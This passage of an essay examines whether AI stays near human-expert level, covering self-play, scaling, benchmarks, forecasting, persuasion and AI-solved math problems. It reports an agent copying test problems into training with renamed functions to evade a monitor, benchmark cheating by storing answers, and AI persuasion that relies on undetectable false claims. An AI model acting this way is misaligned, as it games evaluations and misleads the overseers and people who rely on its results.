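plus a small penalty for extreme values. The first part teaches the network to predict winners, and the second teaches it to choose at a glance the moves it previously found by searching. The next search starts from this better network and finds better moves still. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. These are its Elo ratings on DeepMind's scale:

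| Program | Training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | self-play only | 5,185 |

DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate expert players. Imitating experts turned out to be a different skill from playing Go well. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

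AlphaZero, the successor, used the same method for chess, shogi and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

These results refute the idea that human ability is a natural stopping point for learning machines. They don't show that language models will go as far, because board games are unusually easy to train on. A computer can simulate the game perfectly from its rules, tell who won, and play each game with very little computation.

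### Training on checked outcomes

Developers can get some of these advantages wherever a computer can check the result. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary text predictor. DeepSeek gave it math and programming problems without worked solutions and rewarded attempts that put a correct final answer in the right format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%, so pooling helped here too.

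People had written the official answers to many of those problems, but not the reasoning that led the model to them. For formal proofs, even the answer doesn't have to come from a person, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician has found. Models have since settled open mathematical problems, which a system that could only imitate known proofs couldn't do.

Training on checked outcomes needs occasional successes to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6% chance of containing a solution. Training may therefore mostly make models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025. Models trained on checked outcomes did better than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when both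 had enough attempts, often hundreds.

This seriously challenges the idea that such training creates new abilities, although lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in some of them, so guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers. But researchers at Nvidia reported in the same year that much longer training taught a small model to solve some puzzles that the original model had failed in every attempt.

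Even if each round of training only makes rare successes common, the gains can accumulate over many rounds. Earlier rounds may raise a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to one in a hundred, which is high enough for the model to learn from the problem in the next round. AlphaGo Zero began with random games that contained no masterful play, and it surpassed the best human players through repeated training on its own games.

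### The supply of text and computation

Models could still level off for other reasons, including a shortage of text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock. Training sets could grow to the size of the whole stock within a few more generations of models.

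A shortage of text would probably hurt some skills more than others. Models can generate their own practice material in programming and mathematics because a checker discards failed attempts. Model-written essays on history have no comparable filter, and training on unfiltered output can reinforce a model's mistakes. The shortage hadn't visibly stopped overall progress by the summer of 2026, when Epoch's capability index was still rising at about its usual pace.

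Extra computation also buys less and less. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted this equation to the prediction errors of more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text, because even a perfect predictor can't know what someone will write next. The researchers estimated the exponents α and β at 0.34 and 0.28. To halve the removable part of the error, a developer needs a network about eight times as large and 12 times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow about 90 times. A later reanalysis by Epoch implies a factor closer to 50. Halving the removable error again would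 multiply the computation by another 50 to 90 times.

None of this implies a ceiling on capability above E, and a small fall in prediction error can correspond to a large gain in what a model can do. Aschenbrenner's projection already assumes that each step takes a multiple of the computation used for the previous one. But spending can't keep growing forever, and if its growth slows, this source of progress will slow too unless algorithms improve faster.

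In Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said he expected diminishing returns in 2025 from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He expected reasoning to drive progress that year and thought the fundamentals for AGI were in place, so he wasn't predicting a plateau.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably good arguments that scaling up training on checked outcomes would bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, with horizons doubling every 135 days instead of every 210, but there was no very large jump. Greenblatt's disappointment was fair at the time, but by February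 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

Progress from reinforcement learning may slow, partly because expanding it was cheap at first but becomes more expensive as its share of the training budget grows. If it takes up 1% of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

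### Slow experiments and tasks with a true limit

A faster thinker still has to wait for experiments to finish. If a project spends a fifth of its time on thinking and the rest on experiments that can't be sped up, even instant thinking would make it only 25% faster. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a better thinker would need fewer experiments, which may be the larger effect.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the argument that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years because of regulation and safety risks. They accept that trials are a bottleneck but think the argument should also consider whether drug testing itself could become faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

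Experiments in AI research are faster, but they still need time and computing power. OpenAI's researchers used 11 times as much agent working time in October as they had earlier, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But OpenAI had warned in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such figures.

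Slow experiments limit how quickly an AI system can make discoveries and learn from the results. Human experts have to wait for the same experiments, so the delay is not a reason to expect AI ability to level off near theirs.

Other tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't get any better at it, and researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw. Chance also limits how accurate forecasts can be. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%. Forecasters often measure their error as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best forecast then has an average error of 0.21 and a forecast of 60% has an average error of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would score only slightly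 better than a decent one.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people are already close to this kind of limit in some important areas. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This is the most plausible way for AI to level off near human experts, because the limit would come from the task and not from the training data. But such a limit has to be shown separately for each task, and experts may be poor judges of how much room for improvement remains. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol, so there was a great deal of room left in Go.

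### The dispute over judgment tasks

Many valuable tasks have much room for improvement but no quick way to recognize success. A model cannot try a thousand research directions as it would a thousand programming problems, and a good direction may still fail because of bad luck or a lack of money.

Developers can have people grade the proposals instead, or train another model to predict people's grades. But then a version of the imitation argument applies to the grader. A proposal that is too good for the grader to appreciate gets a low mark, so training discourages the model from making others like it. The model may also learn to write proposals that merely sound good. How far AI can progress on judgment tasks therefore depends heavily on whether it can transfer skills from tasks that a computer can check.

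Kapoor and colleagues are doubtful. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes CRUX, a project that asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, calls these findings tentative and says the team wants a larger sample, newer models and perhaps better agent software. It also acknowledges that the researchers are known for a particular position on superintelligence, which could influence their work. They recruited some collaborators who didn't share their views and published the resulting disagreements.

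The rejected papers are good evidence that agents couldn't do this kind of research when CRUX tested them, but weak evidence that the chasm is growing, because showing growth would take at least two rounds of the same test. Kinniment and colleagues have ratings from two dates for one judgment task, and models improved on it, but nobody can say whether that improvement was larger or smaller than the rise in time horizons. The chasm could also grow while performance on both sides of it improves. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

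OpenAI has published evidence for both sides. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. This is the report that acknowledged the gap between METR's tasks and employees' real ones, but it also described rapid improvement on the real tasks:

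| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Someone at OpenAI wanted these tasks done, so AI progress evidently isn't confined to benchmarks. But the mix of tasks changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that the researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Most people don't delegate decisions they think an agent will get wrong.

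The interviews in the report give more direct evidence about judgment. Researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These are impressions from people at a company that sells the agents, and a few examples from two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the examples make it harder to argue that agents contribute only execution.

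David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect AI to go well past human judgment. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* accepts part of the imitation argument. It says that human data is running out as a source of progress, and that systems which rely on people to approve actions in advance can't discover strategies those people underrate. Silver and Sutton propose that agents act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens. For example, an agent that writes cake recipes could learn from reports by people who ate the cake, rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe before it is baked. Health measurements, exam results and energy use could also serve as rewards, and users could tell the agent which of them matter.

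AlphaZero and related systems support Silver and Sutton's view. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more. But all of these systems could practice very quickly. A tutoring agent that learns from students' exam results has to wait for the exam, and it may learn to raise marks without teaching the students anything. Silver and Sutton's proposal would make more tasks checkable, but many of the checks would be slow and imperfect.

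Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by using experiments that people have already done. In 2025, Wen, Si and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks, using published results as the correct answers. On ideas about language processing, their system chose correctly 64.4% of the time, while human experts did no better than chance, at 48.9%. Picking the better of two ideas is part of research taste, and the model learned to do it from checkable outcomes. But it learned only from ideas that someone had thought worth testing and whose value showed up in a benchmark score. Research programs that take ten years to produce results provide far fewer examples to learn from.

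## Measures that continue past the human level

In May 2026, Epoch AI declared the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete. Such tests use text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within a few hours. Epoch recommends keeping most of these features but dropping at least one, which makes a test slower and more expensive to build.

Benchmark designers who give up the text-only format can test models on pictures, as Epoch did with IKEA furniture. They can also set much longer tasks, such as a series of card games in which the player has to learn from earlier games. For tasks that are hard to grade, Epoch suggests using judges from fields where people already assess each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students', and law reviews or short-story contests could do something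 similar.

The last option is to drop the assumption that human experts are better than AI at the task. People can still grade many results that they couldn't have produced. For example, anyone with a tape measure can tell which of two athletes jumped further. A score can keep rising past the human level if it is a physical quantity, a contest result or a cost, because nobody has to know the best possible answer. Epoch also uses unsolved mathematical problems for this purpose, but most available measures come from optimization, contests and real-world events.

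### Optimization tasks

In an optimization task, the goal is to make some number as high or as low as possible. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 such problems from programming contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. In one of them, a program gets a map of pickups and deliveries and has two seconds to plan a route that visits each pickup before its delivery. The score is the length of the route, and shorter is better. Finding the shortest possible route would take far too long, so nobody knows its length, but a computer can measure any proposed route almost instantly.

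The human baseline comes from the roughly 1,000 people who enter each contest. Imajuku and colleagues convert a program's rank among them into a number that usually falls between 0 and 3,500. In their main comparison of models without special agent software, the best model averaged 1,044, while the human contestants averaged 1,260.

AI overtook the best human programmers between AtCoder's 2025 and 2026 world finals. In the 2025 final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. An agent from Sakana AI later won a regular contest against 804 people, using $1,300 worth of computation. For the 2026 final, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who came first and beat OpenAI's system, but nobody did. Understanding AI's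 *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers had chosen a problem that was supposed to favor humans.

Dębiak told Understanding AI that, as a very rough guess, people would have needed a few extra days of work, or longer, to catch up. ALE-Bench's scale can't show such a lead because it depends on rank, and a program that comes first gets the same rank however large its margin. The raw score does reflect the size of the lead, but its meaning differs from problem to problem. A route that is 1% shorter could be a trivial improvement or a superb one, depending on how close it is to the best possible route, which is unknown. No route can be shorter than the best one, so the improvements must eventually get smaller.

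The 40 problems are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Live contests avoid this by using new problems, but they still give the AI a task whose goal someone has already reduced to a single number. For example, a delivery company has to decide how much a late parcel matters compared with fuel before a program can optimize anything.

AlgoTune, a benchmark from 2025, applies the same idea to speed. The AI has to make existing general-purpose numerical programs run faster, and the original programs are the human baseline. Running time has a true zero, so ratios such as "twice as fast" are meaningful. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes AlgoTune's results as moderate speed-ups without new algorithms. The AI can also cheat, for example by storing the answers to likely inputs in the program, so testers have to check the program's output on new inputs.

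PostTrainBench is closer to AI research. Post-training turns a model that can only predict text into a useful assistant. Rank and colleagues give an agent a small base model, which hasn't been through this stage, and ask the agent to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The agent has ten hours, one powerful graphics chip and access to the web, but no starter code or training data. There are four base models, so a full evaluation has 28 tasks. The human baseline is 51.1%, the average score of the developers' own post-trained versions of these models.

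The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers gained little, so closing the whole gap between the base model and the developers' version on any one of the seven tests adds about 6.2 points to the average.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a record of 27.9%. Some of this progress was superficial. The base models scored 7.5% without worked examples in the prompt and 18.1% with a few, because without them the models often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach around 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions. Getting past 50% would probably take reinforcement learning, a stronger model to learn from, or new methods.

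*TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, gives results for newer agents on one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Developer's version | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Claude Opus 4.8's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 84.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% |
| Health advice | 29.6% | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| School math | 82.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% |
| Competition math | 26.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Creative writing | 49.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% |
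| Weighted average of all seven tests | 44.8% | 36.5% | 30.8% |

The base model averaged 4.5%, so Sol closed about four fifths of the gap to the developer's version. It used ten hours on one chip, whereas official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours. But the agent could train a separate model for each test, while the developer had to make one model that was good at everything. Sol's 93.5% therefore shows that it can beat a professional team on a narrow target, but it doesn't show that Sol could have produced the team's model.

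Epoch points out that scores can keep rising past 51.1%. They cannot exceed 100%, because each of the seven tests has a maximum score, and a small model will probably reach its limits well below that. Rank and colleagues plan to replace the tests and base models as agents improve.

The easiest way for an agent to raise a test score is to train the model on the test's questions. Rank and colleagues forbade this and used another language model to look for violations. It raised 23 flags across five agents, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems but changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking, but the evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags.

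Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a higher PostTrainBench score may come from a better harness or from practice on similar tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised their scores by adding structure to the agent's workflow, and it generates tasks like the benchmark's for agents to practice on.

### Chess engines beyond the champions

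Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, and developers still measure their progress by having them play each other. Scoring a game doesn't require an examiner who understands the moves, because the rules determine who won. Language models also compete head to head on sites such as LMArena, but the result depends on whether voters can recognize the better answer.

In May, the international chess federation FIDE (2026) reported that the Turkish prodigy Yagiz Kaan Erdogmus had become the youngest player ever to pass a rating of 2,700, a landmark for elite human players. That month, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in fast games. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the 1,092-point gap is only approximate. But Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any human even on old hardware.

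Draws then made it hard to measure how much better one engine was than another. If 90% of the games between two engines are draws, the stronger engine can score at most 55%, even if it wins all the others. An engine that scores 55% this way gets a lead of 35 Elo points, whether it is slightly or vastly better than its opponent.

The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) say that the draw rate approaches 90% when closely matched top engines have plenty of time and start from balanced positions. They therefore make engines begin from openings that favor one side. Each pair of engines plays an opening twice, swapping colors. If the opening is too balanced, both games end in draws, and if it is too lopsided, the favored side wins both games, so each engine wins once. A stronger engine can win from the favored side and draw from the other when the opening falls between these extremes.

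Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a 100-game match between Stockfish and its rival Leela in which the openings became steadily more unbalanced. After 70 games, each engine had won five. In the last 30, Stockfish won nine and Leela won three, so a game was nearly three times as likely to have a winner as before. Stockfish's lead could be luck, since 12 coin tosses come out at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. But Sadler reports that the previous season's final was also level as late as game 51, and that Stockfish finished with 18 wins to nine as the openings became more unbalanced.

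Chess engines are still getting better. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 points over their predecessors. These gains are similar in size, but the number of points depends on the openings used in the tests. Lewis worried that AI test-makers could keep scores rising by designing tests that detect smaller and smaller differences, and chess testers do this deliberately. Their results show that the new version is stronger, but not that 44 points is as large an improvement as it was when engines rarely drew.

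Ratings at the top stay close together even when the starting position changes. In September, the three best engines on the CCRL list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, were within 20 points of each other, with margins of error of eight or nine points. TCEC expects draws to become harder to avoid as engines improve. Two perfect players swapping sides would split every pair of games evenly, whatever the opening, because each position has a fixed result under perfect play. A contest between equals therefore can't show how good they are, and nobody knows how far today's engines are from perfect play.

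Developers could also tune an engine for the openings it plays most often. In one 100-game test between leading engines, TCEC found that 88% of the games fell into five opening categories. TCEC's unfamiliar starting positions make such tuning less useful, but the organizers' choice of openings can then affect who wins. A higher rating reflects only better play, so an engine could gain hundreds of points without becoming any better at explaining a move to a student.

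### Hurricane tracks

Meteorologists can also score a forecast of a hurricane's path without an expert examiner, by measuring the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by up to 30% at five days. The model was ahead at most forecast lengths for the second year in a row.

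The model learned from records of past weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the 2026 figures, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract. The records contain what storms did, not only what forecasters expected, so this kind of training doesn't limit a model to forecasters' accuracy.

The official forecast is a complicated human baseline, though. The center's forecasters use AI models themselves, and Google DeepMind (2026) says that its model helped them predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening in 2025. They also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent, because a model's predicted track can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours and officials can't order and cancel an evacuation each time. For Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model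 had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around at first. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Some of the 30% may therefore come from the forecasters' preference for consistency, which average error doesn't measure.

Google DeepMind says its three-day storm forecasts are now as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it equates to about a decade of progress in meteorology. The extra day has clear practical value, for example to a hospital that has to evacuate. Forecast errors can't fall below zero, and the real limit is probably higher because weather is chaotic, but forecasters can tell whether errors are shrinking without knowing that limit. They do need to compare forecasts of the same storms, because everyone's errors fall in a season when storms are easy to predict.

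Track error also leaves out a storm's intensity. DeepMind's model only kept up with the official forecasts on intensity, and a tool that combines several models did best. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model beat the centre's conventional model on tracks but showed no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A developer who reported only the track results could have presented it as one of the best hurricane models in the world.

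Tomorrow's weather can't be in the training data, so weather forecast scores are harder to inflate than exam scores. But a forecaster can still tailor its forecasts to the scoring rule. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass east or west of an island. If the score depends on the square of the error, the forecast with the best expected score puts the storm directly over the island, even though the storm will probably miss it.

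### Persuasion

Researchers can measure whether an argument worked without knowing the best argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had thousands of people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person, and rate it again. The researchers then subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

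| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human baseline is unusually strong. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the debating and public groups, and none exceeded the AI's average, which is a stronger result than most claims about expert level.

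In a separate experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is much more certain.

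Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Whether AI is past expert level at persuasion therefore depends on whether writing speed counts as part of the skill, as it probably would for a political campaign.

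A developer could also raise scores on this measure in a harmful way. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Training a model only to change people's ratings would do little to keep its claims accurate.

A further gain on this measure would mean a larger change of opinion just after a conversation, not necessarily a lasting one. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The scale also has a ceiling, since someone who donates the whole pound can't show that they would have given more. The participants were paid volunteers texting with strangers, so the results may not carry over to a canvasser on a doorstep or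 a doctor talking to a patient.

### Cost and speed at equal quality

An AI system can also make progress by doing the same work faster or more cheaply. Version 17 of the chess engine Stockfish can analyze games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, according to its developers. AI weather models don't need the massive supercomputers that physics-based models run on (Murphy, 2026, *How AI speed and human insight make hurricane forecasts more accurate*).

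Doing the same task for less money or in less time is a separate kind of progress, because the system may not be able to do anything new. Money and time have the advantage of being ratio scales, unlike the ECI, and measuring them makes saturated tests useful again. Scores on GPQA Diamond barely distinguish the best models, but the cost of reaching 95% on it can keep falling for years. ARC Prize could likewise compare models by how many moves they need in its puzzle games, without capping the score at the human baseline.

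Lower costs can lead to new abilities when people spend the savings on more attempts. If a computer can check the answers, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries becomes useful as soon as a hundred tries are affordable. This works less well for judgment tasks, because someone still has to read all hundred answers.

Costs are easy to misreport, however. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. A full evaluation cost $600 to $750 in model fees for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than $35 for GPT-5.2, at least a 17-fold difference. Renting the chip for all 28 tasks costs up to another $840 for each agent, so if both used their full time, their total bills differed by less than a factor of two. A company can also cut its model fees to attract customers without making the model any more efficient.

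## Open problems solved by AI as evidence

Mathematics has thousands of unsolved problems that can serve as a test. The people who posed them don't know the answers, so their knowledge doesn't limit the ability a solver can demonstrate. The human baseline is also much tougher than on a timed exam, because experts have tried to solve the famous problems for years or decades and failed.

Mathematicians can still verify a solution to an open problem, because checking a step of a proof is usually far easier than thinking of it. They can also translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but the statement may take only a few lines even if the proof takes thousands. Open problems also have no official answers that could be wrong, as several in TheoPhysEval were.

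But a problem can also stay open because hardly anyone cares about it, so it matters who chose the problems and why.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 unsolved problems at the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians decides which are notable enough to include. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem in even the lowest of the four tiers must have been posed at least ten years ago and worked on by at least two independent teams. A solution to a top-tier problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

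The solution to each problem is hard to find, but a program can check it. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one with 668 rows. The number of ways to fill a grid of that size has more than 134,000 digits, so a computer can't try them all, but it can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed solution almost instantly.

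Epoch gives each leading model four attempts at every problem, with web search, programming tools and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. If the checking program accepts an answer, a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts. Epoch then retires the problem, because a later solution wouldn't be a discovery. For this reason, models don't get percentage scores.

In August, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited three people and Claude with the solution. The label is provisional, in case the people turn out to have supplied the main ideas. In the same month, Epoch credited humans with solving a problem about M23, a collection of about ten million symmetries. The team had used AI, but one member said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear". By September, Epoch had seen several problems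 solved by people who directed an AI closely and would probably have failed without it, so it added a "human + AI" label.

The benchmark covers only part of mathematics. Most of its problems ask for a specific object or algorithm, and Epoch acknowledges that AI may be especially good at these. It also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems can't be solved as posed, for example because the object doesn't exist. A perfect solver might therefore get only 30 to 45 of the 50 past the checking programs. OpenAI has bought access to those programs, which would let it test as many candidate answers as its budget allows.

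### Counting solved problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%.

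*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then checks which have since been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four.

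Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth (78 of 372). These shares suggest that AI is not mainly good at counterexamples, even though a computer can search for a single exception that refutes a general claim, whereas a proof often has to cover infinitely many cases.

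### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbors and each pair involves two points.

Shrinking the grid so that five steps equal one unit gives more pairs. Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners instead of four, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other distances give more partners on larger grids, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, n points would form fewer than n^(1+δ) pairs once n is large enough.

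An OpenAI model disproved this in May. The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with number systems of more and more dimensions, which contain far more numbers of size exactly 1. Adding any of these numbers to a point gives another point one unit away. Projecting the construction onto the plane gives n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, for infinitely many values of n. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that δ can be 0.014. An advantage that small appears only with astronomically many points, but it then grows without limit.

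Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and published a simpler version. Two teams have translated it into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line translation that assumes two older theorems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a formula always gives different outputs for two different inputs that are close enough together, then it gives different outputs for any two different inputs, however far apart.

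*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) presents a formula with three inputs, found with Anthropic's Fable model, that disproves the conjecture. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last of the three outputs is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 0 for the first input because x = 0, and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the second. The rest of the check is a short calculation showing that a quantity called the Jacobian is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that the formula gives nearby inputs different outputs.

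The conjecture is therefore false for three or more inputs. It is easy to prove for one input, and in July Tao described the two-input case as open.

### The local smoothing conjecture

When waves from different places meet, they can pile up into a sharp peak, which soon spreads out again. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, specifies how much smoother a wave must be on average over a stretch of time than at its worst single moment.

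On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved a limit on how sharply waves can focus, and they put the proof into Lean the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a set can take up if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians can break a wave into pieces that travel along long, thin tubes, and peaks form where many tubes cross, so a limit on focusing also limits how tightly the tubes, or needles, can overlap. People had settled the conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

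OpenAI published the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In the same release, it announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how slow some computations have to be, is false. OpenAI called these manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

### Minimum spanning trees

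Suppose an engineer has a price for every cable that could link two towns and wants the cheapest network that connects all the towns. A simple method sorts the cables by price and, starting with the cheapest, buys each one unless its two towns are already connected. For a million possible cables, the sorting alone takes roughly 20 million comparisons.

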